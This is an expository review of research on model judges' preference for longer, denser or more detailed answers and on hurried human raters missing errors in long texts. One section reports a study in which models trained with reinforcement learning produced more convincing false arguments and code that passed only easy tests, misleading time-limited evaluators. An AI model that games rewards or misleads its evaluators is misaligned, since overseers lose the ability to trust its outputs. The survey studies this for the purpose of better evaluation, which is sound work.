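GPT-4o as a judge chose correctly in 85.3% of pairs where the more informative answer was right but only 26.3% where the less informative answer was right, a bias of 59.0 points. Random guessing would score 50% on both kinds of pair, for a bias of zero, and always choosing the more informative answer would score 100% and 0%. GPT-4o's overall accuracy was still 66.5%, because the less informative answer was right in only about a third of the benchmark's pairs. Removing the picture lowered that accuracy by one point, so GPT-4o can hardly have been checking the answers against it.

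Informative answers are usually longer, so the bias could have been a preference for length. To test this, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer in each pair by repeating or rewording its content, with instructions to add no information. They then measured the bias again on only the pairs whose lengths differed by no more than five words. GPT-4o's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, Llama 3.2's from 52.9 to 40.2, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7. Length therefore accounted for part of the preference, but at least three quarters of it remained in each of these models.

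That remainder may be somewhat too high, since a judge may mark down the padded answer for repetition. Even so, the result suggests that the preference for information Hu and colleagues described extends to false information. In these pairs the more informative answer was worse, often because its extra details were wrong, and the judges usually chose it anyway.

The study cannot establish whether people have the same bias, because it treats the human choices as correct, which makes the human bias zero by definition. The researchers also found many mistakes in the human choices and corrected them before running their tests. One of those mistakes shows that at least some people also preferred a precise but false answer. Annotators chose an answer that counted 27 flags in a picture over one that said there were too many to count, although the picture showed far more than 27.

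The judges can do better when they have to look for errors before choosing. Zou and colleagues had each judge correct both answers against the picture, merge the corrections into one reference text, and compare the original answers with it. On pairs where the more informative answer was worse, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, still below chance.

These tests used models from 2025 and earlier, and newer judges may be less biased. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that a measure of bias towards padded text was 0.55 for a small Qwen model and about 0.13 for MiniMax's much more accurate models. It is unknown whether the preference for false detail shrinks in the same way. That preference may be harder to remove, because a judge can recognise padding from the text alone but needs outside knowledge to recognise an invented fact.

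### How dense readers want a summary to be

If people and model judges preferred different densities, training on the judges' scores could make text too dense for readers. Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) compared the two directly in *From Sparse to Dense*, using a method they devised called *Chain of Density*. GPT-4 first wrote a loose summary of a news article, about 70 words long. It then rewrote the summary four times, each time adding one to three missing entities (names, places, dates and similar details) and making room for them by cutting filler and merging sentences.

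The length therefore stayed almost constant while the number of entities nearly doubled. Four raters read all five versions for each of 100 articles and picked the best. GPT-4 separately gave each version a score out of five.

| Version | Entities per 100 tokens | Share of human first-place votes | GPT-4: informative | GPT-4: coherent | GPT-4: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 | 8.3% | 4.34 | 4.96 | 4.41 |
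| 2 | 12.9 | 30.8% | 4.62 | 4.92 | 4.58 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.0% | 4.67 | 4.84 | 4.57 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 22.5% | 4.74 | 4.75 | 4.61 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 15.5% | 4.73 | 4.61 | 4.58 |

The raters chose version 2 most often, but 61% of their votes went to the three denser versions. Adams and colleagues conclude that people prefer about 15 entities per 100 tokens (words and punctuation marks), which is also the density of summaries written by people. Version 1 did badly partly because the instructions told GPT-4 to fill it with phrases such as "this article discusses".

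GPT-4 gave version 4 its highest overall score and rated version 5 as highly as version 2, which people chose twice as often as version 5. This evidence is too weak to conclude that GPT-4 penalized density less than people did. The human raters were four of the paper's authors, and they agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. GPT-4's top scores differ by a few hundredths of a point, and its average over all five criteria was highest for version 2, the version people chose most often.

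Later comparisons do not show a clear split between human raters and model judges either. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), crowd workers preferred human-written summaries to those of five language models in 66% to 90% of comparisons, and model judges did so in 70% to 95%. Both groups found the human summaries more informative.

The right amount of detail depends on what the reader already knows. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) showed scientific summaries to readers from other technical fields, who found a simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgments. The simplification replaced terms such as "latent variables" with everyday paraphrases, which made the text somewhat less precise. This can make an easier text harder to check, because a vague statement is difficult to prove wrong.

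*Not too long do read* (2025) found that researchers' own very short summaries of papers were easier to read than those of language models, and suggested that the researchers may deliberately use plain language for reviewers and readers outside their field. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of readers preferred research abstracts that a model had edited, compared with 27% to 28% each for abstracts written entirely by people and entirely by a model. A few readers complained that the fully generated abstracts buried the essential points in detail.

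### The cost of reading dense text

Readers' opinions and readability formulas can give opposite results. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) reports scores of about 50 for answers by people and about 20 for answers by language models, on a standard scale where higher scores mean easier text. But in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), which used different texts, readers judged the AI-written text more readable in about 70% of pairs. Readability formulas are typically based on syllable counts and sentence lengths, while readers may care more about how well the sentences connect.

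Reading time is a more direct measure of effort. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite 496 news articles in its own words, keeping every fact and adding none. If it followed these instructions, each article and its rewrite contain the same information, and the shorter of the two is slightly denser.

| | Human article | Model's rewrite |
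|---|---|---|
| Average length | 511 words | 496 words |
| Predicted time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms |
| Predicted total time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s |

If readers had kept the pace they had on the human articles, the shorter rewrites would have taken them about 114.1 seconds, a saving of 3 seconds. They read the rewrites more slowly, which halved the saving. The rewrites had longer and rarer words, which slow readers down, but the words were also easier to predict from context, which speeds readers up. The more the model had shortened an article, the more the time per word tended to rise.

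The reading times for these articles are a language model's estimates rather than measurements. Cekini and colleagues had trained the model on recordings of readers' eye movements. On texts it had not seen, its estimate of the average time per word was off by 15 to 16 milliseconds, more than four times the 3.5-millisecond difference between the human and rewritten articles. The difference could still be real, because averaging over 496 pairs removes random errors. But averaging would not remove a consistent error, such as a tendency to overestimate how long people take to read the words that language models favour. Even if the estimates are right, a difference of 1.5 seconds in two minutes would hardly matter to a rater.

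Density may matter more in combination with length. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, analysed more than 84,000 real conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini about money or health. They looked for replies that users called confusing or asked the meaning of. In the conversations about money, users did this less often after longer replies when density was low, and more often when density was high. The two trends crossed at roughly 150 to 200 words. One plausible reading is that extra words help when they explain a few points and hurt when they add many more.

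That reading is tentative because Wang and colleagues measured density as the ratio of nouns, verbs and adjectives to other words, which is only loosely related to the number of claims. Their study was also observational, and people with harder questions may receive longer and denser replies. The pattern did not appear in conversations about health. Users also ask for clarification only when they notice their confusion, so someone who misses a false claim in a dense reply and feels satisfied has no reason to ask.

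## Whether people or models favour length more

Researchers have published evidence that model judges favour length more than people do and evidence that they favour it less, sometimes about the same judge. A developer who trains on a judge's scores instead of human ratings will get longer answers in the first case and shorter answers in the second.

### Defining the difference

Take a set of questions, each with two answers of different lengths. Let H be the share of pairs in which people choose the longer answer and M the share in which the judge does, with a tie counting as half. The divergence over length is

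D = M − H

If people choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs and the judge chooses it in 65%, D is +5 points, which means the judge favours length more.

Some researchers measure something other than D, and this accounts for part of the dispute.

### Evidence that models favour length more

Saito and colleagues made an early comparison in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023). They gave GPT-4 pairs of conversations from a public dataset in which people had already marked the more helpful one. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer text, but less often with those who had chosen the shorter one.

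The researchers counted every disagreement with people as an error. They scored each judge by taking its error rate on pairs where people chose the shorter text and subtracting its error rate on pairs where people chose the longer one. GPT-4 scored 0.328, which means its error rate was about 33 percentage points higher when people preferred the shorter text. GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

A positive score does not prove that D is positive. In an invented example, people and a judge each choose the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs but disagree on 30 pairs.

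| | Judge chose longer | Judge chose shorter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People chose longer | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| People chose shorter | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

D is zero here, but the score is 0.125, because the judge's error rate is 37.5% (15 of 40) where people chose the shorter answer and 25% (15 of 60) where they chose the longer one. A score of 0.328 could arise in the same way if people and the judge each chose the longer answer 70% of the time and disagreed on 34% of pairs. GPT-4 may well have favoured length more than people did, but the score is weaker evidence for this than it seems.

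In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by comparing the shares directly. Trained annotators judged 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, choosing a winner or a tie separately for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve LLM judges assessed the same pairs, once in each order. People chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time and the judges 64.9%, so D averaged +4.7 points.

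Ten of the twelve judges picked the longer answer more often than people did, with GPT-4o-mini furthest above the human level at +11.3. The other two, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, were about two points below it. Both are small models that often failed to return a usable verdict and agreed poorly with people when they did. A judge that chooses partly at random will pick the longer answer closer to half the time, so noise may explain their low figures.

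The gap depended heavily on the difference in length. For overall quality, D was −0.2 points when the lengths were within 25% of each other and +9.1 when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. It also varied by language, from +8.9 in Norwegian and Spanish to −2.8 in Hindi, where the annotators chose the longer answer 77% of the time. Only 15 annotators covered the seven languages, with one annotator per pair, so some of the variation between languages may reflect personal taste. Individual judges varied too. GPT-5 was above the human level on average but 4.4 points below it in English.

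The annotators called a tie in 72.4% of truthfulness judgments and 94.6% of safety judgments, which pulls the human share towards 50%. The judges called far fewer ties, and when a judge chose between answers the annotators had tied, it picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. So part of the gap on truthfulness and safety comes from judges using length, or something that goes with it, to separate answers the annotators considered equal. On overall quality, where the annotators called a tie only 13.8% of the time, D was +3.2 points.

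The evidence is more mixed for spoken answers. In *MTalk-Bench*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) had people and three models compare recorded replies from voice assistants. They measured length in seconds, and preference for length as the share of choices that went to the longer reply minus the share that went to the shorter one.

| Rater | Chose the longer reply | 95% interval | Longer minus shorter |
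|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% | 56.7–60.6% | 17.3 points |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% | 55.2–59.0% | 14.2 points |
| People | 56.5% | 53.6–59.3% | 12.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0% | 50.1–53.9% | 4.1 points |

Du and colleagues conclude that model judges overvalue long replies more than people do. Their figures support this only weakly. Two model judges favoured length more than people did, but chance could explain differences that small. The clearest difference was between people and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which favoured length less than people did.

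### An experiment that changed the length on purpose

The widest gap comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which examined five features common in AI-written text: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions and then rewrote each answer to have more of that feature. For length, it was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else. It then rewrote the long version to make it shorter.

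The researchers compared the two rewritten versions with each other rather than with the original. Rewriting can make unrequested changes, such as smoothing the style, and a comparison with the original would have mixed those changes with the change in length. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote decided the preferred version. Four reward models and three LLM judges assessed the same pairs.

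Bharadwaj and colleagues calculated the correlation between having more of each of five features and being the preferred answer. The average correlation was −0.12 for people, who mildly avoided the features, and +0.36 for a reward model, which tended to choose them. On length, the reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and people in 33.7%, so D was about +26 points.

The instruction to "change nothing else" did not always work. In one sample pair, the short answer states in ten words that regular exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version is a single 41-word sentence that also mentions jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and cortisol levels. People who rejected it may have disliked the clumsy style as much as the length.

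The raters' choices also seem to conflict with the trial in which people at a conference gave padded peer reviews higher scores. This may be because those people were scoring reviews, while the raters here saw a short and a long version side by side. Padding is easier to recognise next to a shorter text that makes the same points.

Some of the reward models' biases may have come from people. In a sample of their training data, when only one of two answers had a list-like structure, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that training can turn mild tendencies like these into strong ones.

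They tried to reverse the effect with *counterfactual training*, which adds invented examples to the training data. They had GPT-4o lengthen answers that people had rejected, then trained the reward model to prefer the answers people had chosen over these longer versions, so that the training data included many long answers that lost.

After this training, the reward models preferred the longer version in about 45% of pairs, down from 60.1%, which closed more than half of the gap with people. But the share of pairs on which they disagreed with the human majority fell by only 3.4 points, with an interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0, so it is unclear whether they got better at identifying which long answers people dislike. For structure and sycophancy, which the models had not favoured more than people did, the same method slightly increased disagreement.

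### Evidence that people favour length more

Maia Polo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with Bridge, the statistical model introduced earlier. Its equation is

Z_l = βZ_h + γX

Z_h is a score for how much people like an answer, Z_l is the judge's score for it, and X is a feature such as length. The constant β converts between the two scales. The coefficient γ is how much the judge's score changes when X rises by one unit and the human score stays the same. If γ is negative for length, the judge gives long answers less credit than people do. When two answers are compared, the scores measure how far the second beats the first, and X is the difference in length.

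Nobody can observe Z_h, so the researchers estimate the equation indirectly:

1. They obtain the judge's probability for each possible verdict, either from the model's internal probabilities or by asking it the same question 50 times.
2. They convert these probabilities into the judge's score, Z_l.
3. They find the values of β and γ with which the judge's scores and the features best predict how people actually voted.

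They applied the method to about 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and about 2,800 answers from BigGen Bench, a benchmark in which people score answers one at a time on a five-point scale, using detailed rubrics. They started with 47 features, including formatting, sentiment and creativity, and merged those that overlapped. The length feature combines counts of words, characters, sentences and distinct words. Each coefficient is for an increase of one standard deviation in the feature.

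| Judge | Length coefficient, Chatbot Arena | Length coefficient, BigGen Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.54 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.90 | −0.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.02 | −0.43 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −1.17 | −0.44 |
| Prometheus 2 | −1.20 | −0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.61 | −0.78 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −2.05 | −0.83 |

Every coefficient is negative. GPT-4.1's coefficient of −0.54 corresponds to an odds ratio of e^−0.54 = 0.58. If GPT-4.1 gave the second of two answers a 50% chance of winning, and that answer were then made one standard deviation longer without changing how much people like it, its odds would fall from 1 to 0.58 and its chance of winning to 37%. For GPT-4.1-nano, the odds ratio is e^−2.05 = 0.13, and the chance would fall to 11%.

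The order of the judges in the table may reflect how well they predict people's votes more than how they treat length. Bridge assigns a large β to a judge whose scores predict human votes poorly, and a large β magnifies all the other coefficients. GPT-4.1-nano's coefficient for length is about four times as large as GPT-4.1's, but so is its coefficient for creativity (−1.27 against −0.32), and its coefficient for bold text is about three times as large (0.74 against 0.25). The difference in their length coefficients therefore doesn't show that GPT-4.1-nano undervalues length four times as much.

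The negative sign needs some caution because Saito and colleagues sorted pairs by what people chose, which can make a judge look too fond of length. Sorting the same pairs by what the judge chose has the reverse effect. In the table of 100 invented pairs, people disagreed with the judge in 15 of the 40 cases where it chose the shorter answer and 15 of the 60 where it chose the longer one. Sorted this way, people appear to favour length more than the judge does, although D is still zero.

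Bridge works in this second direction, because it starts from the judge's score and tests whether length helps predict the human vote. If people favour length and the judge sometimes disagrees with them for reasons that none of the features capture, length will help predict the vote even when the judge favours length just as much. Maia Polo and colleagues checked that Bridge could recover biases they had planted, but in those tests GPT-4o-mini both simulated the human ratings and acted as the judge, so there was little besides the planted bias to make the two differ. The problem should be smallest for the judges that predict people best, and GPT-4.1 does have the coefficient closest to zero. How much of the measured difference in length preference would remain without this problem is unknown.

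### Why the results conflict

| Study | Human raters | Why the lengths differed | Who favoured length more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saito and colleagues | Raters of chatbot conversations | Natural variation | Models |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | Trained annotators | Natural variation | Ten of twelve models |
| Du and colleagues | Crowd workers and people recruited through a public link | Natural variation, in seconds | Unclear for two models, people for the third |
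| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Paid crowd workers | GPT-4o rewrote the answers | Models, by a wide margin |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | Chatbot Arena visitors, BigGen Bench annotators | Natural variation | People |

The choice of judge cannot explain the conflict. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini exceeded the human level by more than any other judge, and by 14.5 points in English, yet its length coefficient in Bridge is −1.02. Llama 3.1 8B shows the same reversal. The prompts explain little of the conflict. On Chatbot Arena, Maia Polo and colleagues told the open-weight judges to value concise answers, which could have lowered the coefficients of Llama, Selene and Prometheus. But the GPT models also have negative coefficients, and they were not given that instruction.

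The type of human rater is a more promising explanation, but it is also insufficient. Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask their own questions, often for fun, and may enjoy long, lively answers more than paid annotators would. Maia Polo and colleagues did find that people there valued creativity more than the model judges did. But the length coefficients were also negative on BigGen Bench, where people marked answers against rubrics.

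Maia Polo and colleagues discuss a different conflict, between their results and the length-controlled win rates of Dubois and colleagues. Dubois and colleagues found that removing the effect of length brought a ranking of whole models closer to the Chatbot Arena ranking, which seems to imply that the judge overvalued length. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the earlier analysis ranked whole systems, while theirs looked at single answers. This could be right, since one model's longer answers may be more complete, while a model that always writes at length may be no better than its rivals. But the other four studies in the table also compared single answers or conversations, so this explanation does not account for the reversal.

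Padding probably accounts for the size of the gap that Bharadwaj and colleagues found. GPT-4o had to lengthen each answer whether or not there was anything to add, so the extra words were worth less than those in a naturally longer answer. But padding cannot explain why model judges favoured length more than people did, because Mikhailov and colleagues used ordinary answers from different models and most of their judges still showed a stronger preference for length than people.

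The remaining difference is which features each analysis holds constant. *PRIMEAPE* holds none constant, so if a judge likes bold text and long answers contain more of it, the judge will seem to like length. Bridge measures the preference for bold text separately. Every judge valued bold text more than people did on Chatbot Arena, though not on BigGen Bench. But this preference is too weak to reverse the result. GPT-4o-mini's coefficient for bold text on Chatbot Arena is 0.50, so it would take two standard deviations of extra bold text to cancel one of extra length.

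Bridge also includes a rating of how concise each answer is, which may matter more. If two answers are equally concise, the longer one presumably contains more content. The length coefficient in Bridge may therefore measure how raters respond to added content, while the rewriting experiment measures how they respond to added words.

In that case the findings are compatible. People may give more credit than model judges do for a longer answer full of substance, and less for a wordy one. This fits both the negative coefficients in Bridge and the 33.7% in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. It is a guess, because none of these studies varied content and wordiness separately and showed the resulting answers to both kinds of rater. More simply, the sorting problem may have produced much of the negative effect in the coefficients, and the direct comparison of shares in *PRIMEAPE* may be closer to the truth.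 The gap would then average a few points for ordinary answers and grow when one answer is much longer.

There is little evidence on either side about specialist questions. Mikhailov and colleagues preferred to use questions that annotators could judge without expertise. When Maia Polo and colleagues analysed the technical questions on Chatbot Arena separately, no feature had a statistically significant coefficient, but they could have missed a real effect because the sample was small.

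### Which human verdicts should a judge match?

Maia Polo and colleagues advise developers to correct a judge toward human preferences. Bridge does this by rearranging its equation to estimate the human score:

Z_h = (Z_l − γX) / β

GPT-4.1's coefficient is −0.54, so subtracting γX adds 0.54 to the score for each standard deviation of extra length. If β is 1, the correction raises the chance of winning from 50% to 63% for an answer that is one standard deviation longer. It makes the judge favour length more because the people who supplied the votes favoured length more than GPT-4.1 did.

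This correction is right for a developer who wants to predict those people's votes, but it can be wrong for one who wants correct answers. Suppose that hurried raters choose the longer answer in 65% of pairs, a judge does so in 55%, and careful evaluators with no deadline do so in 50%. The judge favours length too little compared with the hurried raters (D = −10 points) but too much compared with the careful evaluators (D = +5). Correcting the judge to match the hurried raters would move it from 55% to 65%, which is 15 points from the careful evaluators' rate instead of 5.

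The correction copies the raters' mistakes. If they approve a long answer because they ran out of time before reaching the error, the corrected judge will learn to approve such answers too, even if it originally caught the error. The harm depends on how often hurried raters miss errors in long answers.

The human raters in these studies had very different amounts of time. Annotators in *PRIMEAPE* spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair. The English answers averaged about 240 words, so reading both would take about two minutes, leaving about ten to check facts and write five short justifications. Crowd workers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were expected to take three to four minutes, including writing a justification. Visitors to Chatbot Arena can vote after only glancing at the answers.

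The annotators with 12 minutes usually chose the longer answer, while the crowd workers with less than half that time usually rejected it. But the two groups judged different texts, and the longer answers in *PRIMEAPE* may have been better. None of the five studies showed the same pairs to people with and without a deadline, which would be necessary to isolate the effect of time.

Careful evaluators with no time limit, used as a reference, may also prefer the longer answer in most pairs because it covers more of what the user asked. A developer correcting a model judge for length should therefore base the adjustment on which long answers these evaluators approve, rather than simply adjusting the judge until it picks the longer answer half the time.

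Careful verdicts take a long time, but correcting a judge does not require many. Maia Polo and colleagues note that Bridge works with any reference, including a consensus of several annotators. In their tests, between 20 and 320 human labels were enough to bring a judge's scores closer to people's, without using any features. At 12 minutes each, 320 verdicts would take 64 hours.

Finding out which features a judge treats differently from human raters takes more data than improving its scores overall. With a tenth of the BigGen Bench ratings, fewer than 300, the method detected only 14% of the differences it found in the full set. With half the ratings, it detected 60%. A strong effect such as length should be easier to detect than most, but a developer with a few hundred careful verdicts could still improve a judge's overall scores without knowing whether it gives long answers too much credit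 or too little.

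## Errors that people miss in long answers when time is short

The second premise of the argument is that people short of time miss more errors in longer or denser answers. This premise also matters to anyone who corrects a model judge to match hurried raters. The evidence comes from a few experiments on AI-written text and from research on code review. Few of these studies deliberately vary length or time, so this section starts with a simple model of how people miss errors.

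### A simple model of missed errors

Suppose an answer makes n claims and exactly one of them is false. The rater has time to examine k claims and picks them without knowing where the error is. If they examine the false claim, they notice the error with probability d. Their chance of catching it is

d × min(1, k/n)

where min(1, k/n) is the share of the claims they get to. The model is an illustration and does not come from data. With k = 10 and d = 0.8, the rater catches the error 80% of the time in an answer with 10 claims, 40% with 20 claims and 20% with 40. If they accept every answer in which they find nothing wrong, their rates of false acceptance are 20%, 60% and 80%.

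Padding lowers k because the rater spends time reading it, and density raises n. The table shows both effects for a rater who has three minutes, reads four words a second and needs six seconds to examine a claim.

| Version | Words | Claims (n) | Time left after reading | Claims examined (k) | Chance of catching the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 480 | 20 | 60 s | 10 | 40% |
| Padded | 600 | 20 | 30 s | 5 | 20% |
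| More claims, same length | 480 | 40 | 60 s | 10 | 20% |
| Same claims, half the words | 240 | 20 | 120 s | 20 | 80% |

The last two versions are equally dense, with one claim per 12 words, but the rater is four times as likely to catch the error in the shorter one.

Long answers often contain several errors. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 40 claims has four false ones. A rater who checks ten of the 40 claims, and recognizes 80% of the false ones they check, has about a 60% chance of catching at least one error, which is enough to reject the answer. But on average they catch 0.8 errors and miss 3.2. In an answer with ten claims and one error, the same rater would miss only 0.2 errors on average. Length therefore does less harm to a rater who only has to accept or reject an answer than to a reader who relies on every claim in it.

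*Counting the Bandages* uses a smoother rule from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden targets. If an error takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

With κ = 5, a rater has a 45% chance of finding an error within three minutes and an 86% chance within ten. If a text twice as long takes twice as long to search, κ is 10 and the chances fall to 26% and 63%.

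The same paper works out how long a person should check when nobody sets a deadline. In its example, κ is 5, repairing an error takes 10 minutes, and an error that gets through takes up 600 minutes later. If a tenth of the drafts contain an error, checking each draft for about 12 minutes takes the least time overall, and 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. Doubling κ raises the best checking time to about 18 minutes and the share of bad drafts to 1.7%. So even a person who balances checking time perfectly against later delays lets more errors through when a text is harder to search. A contractor who never has to spend the 600 minutes has less reason to check for that long.

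### Wrong answers that pass a three-minute check

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested raters under a time limit, using small language models that are now old. In the first task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage. They saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. Three to five readers with no time limit chose the reference answer.

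In the second task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a given problem. They could run the program on their own inputs. A judgment counted as correct if it matched the program's result on a fuller set of tests, which averaged 34 per problem. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, so they had a reason to be careful.

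The evaluators judged outputs from each model before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which. The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments and once with one that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

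| Task and source of the reward | False acceptance before | False acceptance after | All judgments wrong before | All judgments wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The false-acceptance figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Across all questions, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after training, although the outputs were barely more correct.

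A drop in effort does not explain the extra mistakes. On the reading task, evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The evaluators' comments suggest other reasons they missed errors. The trained question-answering models produced more believable false evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers, while the untrained model sometimes switched from supporting one choice to supporting the other. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Evaluators who could not follow the code relied on their own tests, which were often too simple. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

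The study did not isolate the effect of length or of the time limit. Training changed the evidence, consistency and structure of the outputs together, and nobody judged short and long versions of the same output or judged the same outputs without a time limit. In the reading task, the longest text was the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, and would take almost 16 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. An evaluator could read at most a fifth of it before the deadline, so even a short argument was difficult to check against it.

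In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what the experiment shows about training. They inspected the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received no passage at all. A model trained this way can still learn to sound right, even though it has little chance to learn to answer correctly.

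Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, using the full passages, a newer language model and several smaller fixes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They report that Wen's team considers the limited information part of the design, because human evaluators also have limited information.

In the programming task, training capped each program at 384 tokens. The critics suspect this encouraged the model to write denser code that people found harder to read. If they are right, the evaluators struggled more because of the code's density than its length, but nobody has tested this.

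Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and most of their criticisms do not affect its measurements. People with three minutes accepted 65% to 70% of the trained models' wrong answers, whatever led the models to write them that way. The criticisms make it less certain that ordinary training produces such misleading arguments.

### Short, medium and long explanations

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, compared how well people detected errors in answers of different lengths. Their 24 participants judged 15 GPT-5 answers to questions from a standard critical thinking test. Each answer contained a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight were correct. In the other seven, the researchers planted an error in the conclusion and left the analysis unchanged.

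The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into three groups by length. The table gives their statistical model's estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught the error in a wrong answer | 25% (13–42) | 54% (36–71) | 31% (17–49) |
| Accepted a correct answer | 72% (53–85) | 81% (72–88) | 80% (54–93) |

Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length answers may be a "sweet spot", with enough structure to engage readers but not enough text to overwhelm them. The fall from 54% to 31% fits the idea that long text overwhelms readers, but the low figure for short answers does not. The intervals are wide and overlap. Each length group had only two or three of the seven wrong answers, each to a different question, so a single obvious contradiction could have produced the peak.

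Even the longest answer takes less than 40 seconds to read, and the researchers neither limited nor measured reading time. The findings are also limited because every error was in the conclusion, so a longer analysis gave readers more material that contradicted it. Readers get no such help with a false date in the middle of a long answer.

Some participants noticed the contradiction, and one described "a switch at the end". But by these estimates, people missed between 46% and 75% of the errors in answers that take well under a minute to read. In the simple model, k was probably as large as n, and the problem was a low d. Participants in the Steyvers study also struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones, although the explanations they read were short.

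### Errors at the end of a long review

Programmers often read a colleague's changes before adding them to a shared program, a practice called code review. A change may cover several files, and the reviewer has to decide how much attention to give each one.

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether the order of the files matters in code review. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change of roughly 250 lines in five files. The first and last files each contained a bug, and the researchers swapped those two files for about half of the reviewers. The code and its length were the same for everyone.

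One bug was a missing check for a particular customer level, which denied some customers a discount. When its file came first, 34 of 56 reviewers (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when the file came last. The other bug was a missing command that led to the wrong shipping cost. Reviewers found it 52% of the time when its file came first and 43% when the file came last, a difference small enough to be chance.

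Reviewers had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet about three quarters of them believed the position of the bugs had made no difference to them. Fregnan and colleagues also found that in real changes to 138 open-source projects, later files received fewer comments, even after adjusting for the number of changed lines.

This is good evidence that people examine the end of a long text less carefully, at least in code. A person who starts at the top and tires will mostly miss what comes last, whereas the simple model assumes that the rater picks claims at random. If the least reliable facts in AI-written answers tend to come last, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, errors could collect where readers look least carefully. However, Fregnan and colleagues did not vary the total length, and only one of their two bugs showed a clear effect.

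*Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites Baum and colleagues, who found that reviews of smaller code changes were more effective, and dos Santos and Nunes, who found that larger changes had worse results on every measure of effectiveness they used. It also quotes a programmer who said that beyond 50 lines "my brain doesn't have the capacity to do a good code review". But it cites evidence that larger changes receive more comments and more rounds of revision, so reviewers do give them some extra attention.

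*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared reviews in the Chromium OS project that had caught a security flaw with reviews that had missed one. Reviewers were more likely to miss the flaw when the change affected more code directories, which was the most predictive of the nine factors that distinguished the two groups. They were more likely to catch it when the review took longer. These are correlations, and a change that affects many parts of a program may contain flaws that are harder to recognise however long the review takes.

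### When AI writes more code than people can review

AI coding tools have increased the amount of code people have to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of completed changes per engineer. By April 2026, the company had nearly reached that goal, and AI tools were writing about 90% of the changes.

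The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which human reviewers wrote comments fell from about 39% to 21%, while they still approved about half of all changes without comment. Changes that the company attributed to AI were also larger, with a median of 66 lines compared with 41 for the rest.

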